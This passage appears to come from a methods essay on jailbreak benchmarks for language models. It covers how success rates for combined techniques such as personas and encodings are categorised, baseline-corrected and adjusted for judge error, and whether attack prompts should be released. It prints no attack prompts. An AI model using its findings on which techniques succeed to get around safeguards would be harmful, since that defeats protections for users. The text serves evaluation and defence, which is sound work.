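A reader who knows the number of prompts in each cell can calculate every row of the first table. Encoding is the weaker technique alone, but the cells show that prompts combining it with a persona have a success rate 20 points higher than prompts with only a persona. The category rates don't show this difference. It is evidence that the encoding helped if all the cells use the same requests. Otherwise, it may come from the requests.

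The drawback is that six independent features allow 64 combinations, counting plain requests, so testing each of the 264 MLCommons requests in every combination would take 16,896 prompts per model. Testers can reduce this number by testing only the pairs of techniques that attackers use most often. They would still have full results for those pairs, which is more than a hybrid category provides.

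If researchers publish their rules for placing prompts in categories, as MLCommons does and as Damianakis and Psounis do, a second team can put a combined prompt in the same category as the first team did. But a rule can't make one row of the first table more correct than another. Two papers with clear but different rules will still report different rates, and converting between them requires labels for individual prompts. Converting rates for merged categories also requires these labels, unless researchers publish the counts from before the merge, which needs little effort.

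A paired baseline, like the one in the MLCommons Resilience Gap, corrects for requests that the model would have answered anyway. Nguyen and colleagues add that the baseline should get as many attempts as the attack, so if an attack gets five responses, testers should also send the plain request five times. A paired test can show that a prompt with a persona and an encoding raised the success rate by 30 points, but the tester still has to decide which category the increase belongs to.

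Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack method. Readers can then correct a rate by rearranging the earlier formula:

a = (reported rate − f) / (t − f)

In the invented example, this correction turns the reported 32.5 per cent for encoding back into 10 per cent. It works only if researchers measured the errors on the same sort of replies as the ones they scored. MLCommons apparently did not, so readers can't use its error rates to correct its published scores.

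### The cost of releasing attack prompts

Releasing every prompt with its labels would let outsiders check the classification and regroup the results. It would also publish a tested collection of attacks and let developers train on them. MLCommons gives these two reasons for keeping its prompts private, and it also withholds the instructions it gives its judge. Maple and colleagues are particularly concerned about attacks that work on many models, and about open-weight models, which their developers can't patch once people have downloaded them. JailbreakBench, by contrast, requires people who submit attacks to publish their prompts. SORRY-Bench has a public dataset, but users must request access to it.

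MLCommons keeps the full records for authorised auditors and researchers. Maple and colleagues report that this access has so far included one member organisation's review of the attack implementations. A member can find errors in the code, but reviewers from outside the consortium would be more convincing on whether the prompts belong in their categories.

Readers can regroup results without seeing the text of the prompts. A table could list, for each attempt, a code number for the prompt and the request, the labels on each axis, the model and the judge's verdict. Readers could then calculate rates under any scheme that divides prompts along those axes. They couldn't check whether the labels were right, but outside coders could relabel a sample under controlled access and publish only how often they agreed with the original labels.

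Even a table without prompts would show which techniques work on which models. MLCommons plans to publish each model's results by category once it can attach margins of error. The exception is indiscriminate weapons, where it expects never to publish anything more detailed than averages across all models. It could still release a table that lists models by size class instead of name, which would be enough to show whether the low rate for encoding comes mainly from the small models.
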